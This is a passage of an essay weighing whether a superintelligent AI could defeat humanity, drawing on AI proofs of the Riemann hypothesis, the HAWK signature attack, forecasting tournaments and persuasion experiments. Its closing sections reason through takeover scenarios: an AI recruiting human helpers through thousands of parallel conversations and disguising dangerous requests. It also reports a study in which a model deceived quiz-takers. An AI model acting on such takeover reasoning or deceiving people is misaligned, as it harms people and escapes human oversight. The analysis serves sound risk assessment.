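But the parody doesn't show that anyone will build such an AI. Current models are more like the snake. They can prove theorems that human experts had failed to prove, but they have made fantasy games that nobody would want to play. Suppose ten abilities mattered, and an AI had a 90% chance of surpassing humans at each, independently of the others. It would have only about a 35% chance of surpassing us at all ten.

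An AI might not need to be better than people at everything. For example, it wouldn't have to design good games to break into a computer network. The important questions are whether it would be better at the things that decide a conflict and whether people could exploit its weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor raise similar questions when they talk about power. Their objection is a good reason to be suspicious of arguments that simply assign an AI a score far above Einstein's, but not a good reason to think that people would win.

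### Which observations could settle it

Deutsch told Patel that experiments can't refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble, because it is a philosophical theory. The opposite view is also hard to test. A commenter in the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discussion points out that if there were something humans couldn't think of, we couldn't tell, because we couldn't think of it. But we might still notice its effects. A machine might work when none of our theories predicted it would, just as a weak chess player can lose to a move without seeing why it was good.

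A more practical test would compare AI models with each other. Researchers could give the same hard problem to one copy of a strong model and to a huge number of copies of a weaker one, and give the weaker copies far more time and good ways to share their work. If the weaker copies kept catching up as their number grew, that would suggest that enough ordinary thinking can replace better thinking. If their results levelled off well below the strong model's, that would be evidence that there are ideas a crowd can't put together.

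Even this test couldn't prove that the crowd would never succeed. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the answer, at least one of 5,000 attempts will find it more than 99% of the time. But if all 5,000 fail, the chance per attempt could still be about one in 2,000, in which case another 10,000 attempts would probably produce a success. The test could, however, measure how many weaker minds it takes to replace a better one, which is more useful to know for a conflict with a deadline. The result might not hold for people, who differ from one another far more than copies of a model do.

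Another kind of evidence is whether people can understand what an AI has discovered. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, Davidmanheim (2025) distinguishes two possibilities. Superhuman thinking might be like superhuman chess, where experts can mostly follow games they would lose. Or it might have no such bound and reach levels we cannot understand.

Deutsch's view would be more plausible if experts usually understood an AI's discoveries within a few months and could then build on them without its help. It would be less plausible if the best specialists spent years with an AI tutor and still couldn't explain why a successful theory worked. But understanding an answer is easier than finding it, so even if experts understood every discovery, that wouldn't show that people could have made the same discoveries in time. The recent AI proofs are a good place to start testing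 the view, because mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades and can now study the solutions.

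## Problems in mathematics and cryptography that had defeated experts

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

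For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis guarantees that the error at that size is less than about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar limit for numbers far too large for any computer to check. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that hold if the hypothesis is true. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution.

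### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Anthropic reports that a few months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but had produced a new result about prime numbers as a by-product. When the company announced this in August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved".

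In October OpenAI released 377 AI-generated results, including a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis allows zeros off the critical line, but only within a fixed distance of it. Mathematicians had expected any such proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one used only existing concepts and revealed hidden connections between them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

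Alpöge's approach to the full hypothesis started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove similar statements in a simpler setting. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so the equation has at most *d* solutions. If the polynomial's first *m* − 1 derivatives are also zero at every solution, each solution counts as *m* of the *d* zeros, so there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. The number *m* is called the multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit. But whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so multiplicity was hard to find for the original hypothesis.

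Alpöge recognised an argument in OpenAI's work as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He steered Claude towards combining two ideas that already worked together in a simplified problem. They reached a multiplicity of two, and saw that they could raise it further with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, or a million lifts for numbers up to a trillion.

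By then the work had moved into an area Alpöge says he has not mastered. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The first important step came on 6 October and the last late on 15 November. As a student, Alpöge had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later.

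The credit is hard to divide. Claude failed without Alpöge in the summer, but it may have improved since then, and OpenAI's work had supplied a clue in the meantime. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what AI can do with little human direction, though they also build on human mathematics.

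### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. He mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the figure, but he later said it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. That is still far too long to referee in the usual way.

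A computer can check Lean code of almost any length, but people have to make sure that it is checking the right thing. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.)

- The code uses the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
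- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. This rules out a proof that quietly changes a definition to make the problem easy.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

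*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The proof also covers a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a family of functions related to the zeta function.

These checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true, but they apply only to the code. A written proof that comes with checked code can still be wrong. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this can happen when an AI translates a proof into Lean. They found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written one. Alpöge avoided that problem by publishing no written proof.

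### A human proof on the same day

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who also claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) describes the work as "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft before announcing it.

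If the proof had held, it would have been excellent evidence against "could not", because one person would have proved the same theorem without AI at about the same time. But about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the argument depends on a single step logically equivalent to the hypothesis Masullo was trying to prove, so as it stands the draft restates the problem without solving it. Masullo also considers the draft far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

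The draft is therefore not a counterexample to the strong claim. Its failure is not much evidence for the claim either, since people have been publishing wrong proofs of the hypothesis for years, and one more is little evidence of what they might eventually have managed. The episode is more informative about checking, because an expert had read the draft for months, while readers with AI found problems within hours. The comparison is not fair, since Conrad had also given extensive feedback that Masullo was still working through, but it suggests how much difference AI can make when it is on the human side.

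### Poincaré, linear programming and HAWK

On 4 December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, the study of shape. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main result. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is a different question about three-dimensional spaces.

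Ten days earlier OpenAI had released a new algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under simple limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI solved the other at the same time, by disproving a conjecture about how many edges are needed to get from one corner of a high-dimensional shape to another. But existing software already solves most practical linear programs quickly, so a celebrated result like this may give its discoverer little new power.

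A result in cryptography came closer to a practical threat. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

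According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. A university could have paid a cryptographer for several months with that money, so the expense of searching doesn't explain why people missed the attack. We can't say how much faster the model was, because we don't know how many hours reviewers spent searching during the two years of review.

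### From "had not" to "could not"

In each of these cases AI did something no group of people had done, but it is much harder to say how long people would have needed. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. They presumably expected AI to help, so people working without it might have taken much longer.

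A crude estimate of how soon people would have solved a problem uses only how long it has been open. If it has gone unsolved for *T* years, the chance that it stays unsolved for another *t* years is roughly *T*/(*T* + *t*). The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, which would give people about a 6% chance of proving it within ten more years and a 15% chance within thirty. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so earlier failures may hardly count. If we use fifty years instead of 167, the chances rise to 17% and 38%. "Not for decades" is a reasonable but uncertain guess.

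Those estimates are for mathematicians as they usually work, alone or in small teams that compete to be first. Genewein and colleagues would require a superintelligence to beat a group more like ten thousand number theorists who share every idea for ten years. Nobody has ever assembled such a group, so although AI has outdone mathematicians working separately, we don't know how well they would have done if organised this way.

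The first version of the Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, mostly because nobody had simplified it. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that it proves the same theorems and passes the checks. Someone who wrote 100 lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 680 years to write the first version but about three to write the second, so the length of the first doesn't show that people could never have produced a proof.

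The ideas don't seem to be out of human reach either. The proof extends a method from 1969 and uses many published results. Perhaps the main obstacle was that no one knew all the relevant areas well enough to connect them, which would fit the earlier argument that it helps to have a whole problem in one head. People might never have found the proof, but the case gives little support to the claim that they couldn't have.

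Mathematics is also poor evidence about winning against opposition, because a conjecture does not get harder when someone makes progress on it. HAWK is a better test, since its designers were trying to keep attackers out, but they had to finish their defence before the attack began. They withdrew the scheme within a day of learning of the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), which was easy because nobody had deployed it. Banks relying on HAWK would have needed much longer to replace it, and an AI that meant harm would not have published the attack first.

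A computer can also check the answers to problems like these, while most goals have no such test. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. With a reliable checker, it can make 500 attempts and have a better than 99% chance that at least one is correct. Without a checker or any other way to tell good attempts from bad ones, it has to pick one, and it will be right 1% of the time. An AI planning to overcome human opposition would be closer to having no checker, and a failed attempt would also alert its opponents.

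Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion in the comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He says that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. After earlier results, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but might soon be if the same process continues.

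His point about selection is good, although Claude's failure in the summer is a reminder that unsuccessful attempts get less attention. The step to AI research is plausible too, because researchers can measure whether a new model does better on a test. Some parts of a conflict are also easy to test, such as whether an attack on a code works. It is much harder to test in advance whether a plan will stay secret for a year, or whether a government will react as the plan requires.

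Alpöge and Claude also worked as a team, so their proof is evidence that a person with AI can do what the whole profession had not done without it. An AI trying to defeat humanity would probably have to beat people who have AI of their own, and the proof is not evidence that AI can do that.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

Some critics doubt that the Riemann proof deserves so much attention. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians have traditionally valued proofs for more than certainty. Proofs contain ideas that mathematicians can understand, share and build on, and they let anyone, at least in principle, check a theorem without taking someone's word for it. A computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands, so such a proof may establish a theorem without providing these other benefits.

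Many mathematicians share some of this dissatisfaction. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet, but that the computer's standards were far stricter than his. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had argued in the summer that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about explaining proofs and finding the right ones.

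De Toffoli and Duede have a strong case about what mathematics is for, but their objection hardly matters to how much power AI could have over outcomes. A thief could exploit a broken signature scheme without understanding the mathematics behind the attack. Harmless uses don't require understanding either. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Programmers can now rely on that guarantee without reading the proof. They already had other tests that worked well enough in practice, so the theorem gives them more certainty but little new ability.

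Understanding would matter more to people supervising an AI. They can accept a proof they don't understand if Lean has checked it. But if an AI proposed a new way to run the electricity grid and nobody could follow its reasons, simulations and small trials would give engineers no comparable guarantee, and they would have to take a risk or reject the proposal.

The proof also offers an early test of Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be understood. Human mathematicians didn't yet understand it when Landymore's headline said they can't, eight days after the release. Experts had worked through the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks. With three AI models, Rubinstein wrote a 164-page guide to the full proof in one day and a 265-page version the next. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in more familiar terms, but doesn't yet prove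 any of them outright. McBurnett lists several other efforts, including a 73-page account that Claude drafted under another mathematician's direction, and Axiom's extension of the method to other number systems, which for now depends on three published theorems.

Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, expects the path to real understanding to be "long and difficult". So far, experts seem able to make progress, but they are doing much of the work with AI. They can rely on it because they can check its explanations against the Lean code and have no reason to think Claude would deliberately mislead them. People trying to understand a hostile AI's plans would need help from a different AI that they could trust.

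## Forecasting and persuasion, where human groups may be near the limit

An AI trying to defeat humanity would have to predict how governments would react to its moves, and it might have to persuade people to help it. Being brilliant at number theory doesn't guarantee that it could do either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 article that AI Futures criticises, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not far surpass humans at forecasting or persuasion.

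They think chess is unusual because human limitations matter so much there that a machine can far outperform us. In many other tasks, they expect most of the remaining error to be *irreducible*, meaning that no forecaster could remove it with the information available. If people are already close to that limit, a more capable mind could do only slightly better.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both predictions in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

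Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the article. Computational limits hold us back in chess, intrinsic limits in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. Faster or better thinking is an obvious remedy only for computational limits. A medical researcher often needs a fact that nobody knows yet and has to run a trial to learn it.

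If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI could still be superhuman at hacking or inventing weapons. But it would predict its opponents' next moves no better than a good human team could, and recruit accomplices no better than a good con artist could.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers often measure forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability of *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

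*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, which is the same for every forecaster.

For events that are truly 60% likely, a perfect forecaster scores 0.24 on average. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so even a superintelligence could do only 0.01 better. Distinguishing that lead from luck would be expected to take nearly 400 independent questions. Bad forecasts make a bigger difference, since someone who always says 90% scores 0.33. For events that are 95% likely, the perfect forecaster scores about 0.05, which is much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

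Whether an event is "truly 60% likely" depends on what the forecaster knows, however. Suppose half of these events are really 90% likely and the other half 30%, and some document reveals which are which. A forecaster who reads it can bring the average score down from 0.24 to 0.15. So an AI that can read everything may be able to reduce error that a person with one evening for research cannot.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, which makes the agent, says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people on political and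 social questions.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2026, for example, it asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the AI systems can't copy them.

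That season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots. It then combined each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the two results.

The latest comparison was almost a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The *p*-value was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The earlier gaps were much wider:

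| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, these points measure the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points corresponds to giving that outcome about 22% more probability than the other team did, and a lead of 0.26 points to about 0.25% more.

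A near-tie in one season doesn't prove that the teams are equal. For spring 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the difference in scores, so the professionals could have been well ahead or slightly behind. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the others, although Metaculus warns that there were too few questions of each type to rely on this.

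Individual professionals also still do very well. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places on the combined leaderboard, but only six of the top ten.

Adding bots beyond the first ten made the AI team worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but scores fell as teams grew from ten to around fifty bots, then levelled off. The extra bots were weaker forecasters, so these results don't show what would happen if copies of the best bot were added instead. Those copies would tend to share its mistakes.

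### Parity on ForecastBench

The other main test compares AI with *superforecasters*. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political and economic predictions from experts in the 1980s and waiting to see which came true. The experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group of people who were good at forecasting, and called them superforecasters.

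Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always forecasting 50%. When Harford wrote, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

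On events that are truly 60% likely, even a perfect forecaster would score only 51 out of 100 on this index, so a score of 69 doesn't necessarily leave much room for improvement. How much AI could still improve depends on how predictable the questions are, and nobody knows that.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute adds that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

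Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this a week later. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but several of the criticisms in its *Not So Fast* are good. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In Harford's example of how much difficulty can vary, it is easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

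The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that about eight people forecast on each question. Even a basic commission from the company uses sixteen or more, who can revise their forecasts and have others challenge them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so an AI that matches superforecasters working separately hasn't yet matched the opponents they named.

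ForecastBench also tests several AI systems every two weeks. One forecaster in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* remarks that with enough attempts, some system will pass the human score by chance.

### How much of the skill comes from the market

For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If traders think an event is 36% likely, a bet that pays a dollar is priced at 36 cents, and an AI can get a decent score by repeating that price as its forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and in 26 of 122 cases it submitted the price itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a claim to match human performance can be circular, because the model may only be copying human forecasts.

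*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts, calculates that a forecaster who simply submitted the market price would score about 70.9 on the platform questions. The institute's own test models scored 68.1 when they were given the price, so they would have done better by copying it. When they weren't given the price, they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%.

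Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without that allowance, because others had singled them out before the analysis. Judged that way, both beat the price.

The superforecasters had seen the market prices too, so copying doesn't explain Cassi's tie with them. But they tied at slightly improving an estimate that thousands of other people had already made. An AI planning a secret attack would have no market estimate of whether the attack would succeed. The institute's test models are a poor guide to how well such an AI would forecast, because they lacked the tools of specialised systems. FutureEval is more informative because its bots never see the professionals'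 forecasts, though they may find related markets by searching.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of whether an AI could beat the market at predicting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment points out that its superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market's forecast was in the low 90s. They were right, but the market's forecast was nearly as accurate, and a single decision can't show who is the better forecaster.

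### The Metaculus Cup and the betting markets

In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with about fifty questions, people and bots compete as individuals. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a Preseen bot came third. On 20 August, partway through the summer cup, a bot called Laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places.

With so few questions, luck plays a large part. When Alexander looked at the summer standings in July, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. The Preseen bot that had come third in spring was fortieth. The cups show that AI belongs among the leaders, but not whether AI or people forecast better.

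Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with the near-ties elsewhere, because a bot can make a lot of money without being more accurate than the best people. A skilled person may spend hours finding and analysing one mispriced bet that has room for only a few thousand dollars, while a bot can look for hundreds of such bets every week. The founder did not expect to do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

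Speed and price also matter outside betting. Alexander asked an AI system whether a new project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. In five minutes, and for $8, it estimated a 7% chance. A second system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. So even if AI never becomes more accurate than such a team, it can make forecasts for thousands of decisions that nobody would hire a team to study.

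This helps both sides in a conflict, provided that people believe the forecasts. Alexander admits that believing them can be hard. He asked two systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which is something his own movement is working for, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that this was probably not the kind of question they were good at.

### A decisive test or a game of chance

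Alexander says he has thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction longer than any of their others and has found no decisive refutation. He proposes treating it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops improving, the human level may be special in some way, and AI may also stop near it in persuasion and research. If AI keeps improving, we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. In July 2026, he expected to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

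Alexander himself guessed at the time that AI would catch up in about six months. The best systems were about 5 points behind the professionals on one Metaculus scale and were gaining 0.9 points a month. By November, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions.

Daniel Reeves thinks this is the wrong test. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, he argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A game between two top sports teams, for example, is close to a coin flip. Allowing for home advantage helps a little and studying the players helps a tiny bit more, but after that nobody can do much better.

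Reeves has some evidence from years ago, when he and several colleagues compared how well prediction markets, simple polls and basic statistical models forecast American football, baseball and box-office takings. The markets were only very slightly more accurate.

He therefore expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and far better at most other things. He argues that using AI's small advantage in forecasting to conclude that superintelligence is no great threat would be like drawing that conclusion because a machine can't beat humans at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He limits his prediction to the next couple of years and allows that a real superintelligence might be different.

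Reeves is right that a plateau in forecasting would be weak evidence about other skills. AI has already gone beyond what mathematicians had managed, so no general rule stops it at the human level. But one consequence of his argument favours Narayanan and Kapoor. If political events are nearly random, an AI plotting against us couldn't predict them well either, and a plan that depends on a long series of them will often fail.

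AI Futures responds to Narayanan and Kapoor with the history of forecasting. It argues that their reasoning would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. Each of those limits would have been wrong. Still, AI Futures concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that the room for improvement may be small. Past improvements don't show how much room is left, because each one reduces avoidable error but not irreducible error.

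A small AI lead in 2027 would not settle the argument, because Reeves expects one and Narayanan and Kapoor only say that AI won't "meaningfully" outperform trained people. If AI led a team with good software by as much as the professionals led AI in early 2025, that would be much harder for them to explain. So far AI has gone from far behind to about level, and the change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to show whether it is still gaining or has reached a ceiling.

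### Questions that a plan would depend on

The questions in these tournaments are mostly about what will happen, but someone making a plan needs to know what would happen if they did something. Forecasters call questions of the second kind *conditional*. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought it was still behind the top superforecasters.

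Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose forecasters expect a weak economy if the opposition wins the next election. That may be because a weak economy would help the opposition win, not because its policies would do harm. To separate cause from effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can't do this in the real world, which is one reason AI may improve more slowly at this kind of forecasting.

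Forecasters also do poorly on unprecedented events. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. One surprise is compatible with a 5% forecast, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An AI takeover would be at least as unusual, so both the AI and the people trying to stop it would have to rely on the kind of forecast that has so far been least reliable.

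### Persuading people to act against their interests

A forecaster usually can't change the event they are predicting, but a persuader can try another argument when the first one fails, so it's less obvious that the limit on persuasion is close to the best human performance. AI Futures asks whether someone who had only ever seen their native village could have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. Reeves rejects forecasting as a test but tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful one. He doesn't believe that AI is already superhuman at persuasion.

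Two randomised experiments from 2025 compared models with people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants hold short online debates on social and political topics. Each debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic personal details about the participant they faced, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

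Its opponents were ordinary participants with no training in debate, so this was not the contest Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Moving a few steps towards agreement on a questionnaire is also a much smaller change than doing something that harms you.

Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing persuasion when people's own interests are at stake in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while chatting with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards either the right or wrong answer. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants followed the model's advice about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%.

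When arguing for wrong answers, the model reduced participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points compared with people who took the quiz alone. Human persuaders reduced it by about 8. These participants did act against their own interest, since wrong answers cost them money, but they thought they were getting help.

Whether this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what they mean by persuading someone to act against their self-interest. If deception counts, the experiment is evidence that even a model from 2024 could deceive people better than paid amateurs could, but it isn't evidence about trained persuaders, such as professional fraudsters or intelligence officers. If they mean getting people to do something they know is bad for them, neither experiment tests it. The quiz takers also risked only small sums, and people presumably check advice more carefully when their savings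 or lives depend on it.

Both models are old now, so today's may well do better. But an AI might not need to be more persuasive than the best humans if it could talk to enough people. Suppose it asks strangers to do something dangerous, and one in a hundred agrees. After a thousand conversations, it will almost certainly have found at least one helper. A human fraudster would need months to hold that many conversations, while an AI with many copies could hold them all in one afternoon.

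The people who refuse can also raise the alarm. If one in a hundred agrees and another one in a hundred reports the AI to the police, there is only an even chance that the AI finds its first helper before the first report. To do much better, it would have to choose its targets well or disguise what it was asking for, like the AI in Yudkowsky's story that gets someone to mix proteins without knowing what they are for. The quiz offers some evidence for persuasion by disguise, but researchers can test it only with low stakes, because no ethics board would let them trick people into serious harm.

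## From thinking to results: experiments, resources and opposition

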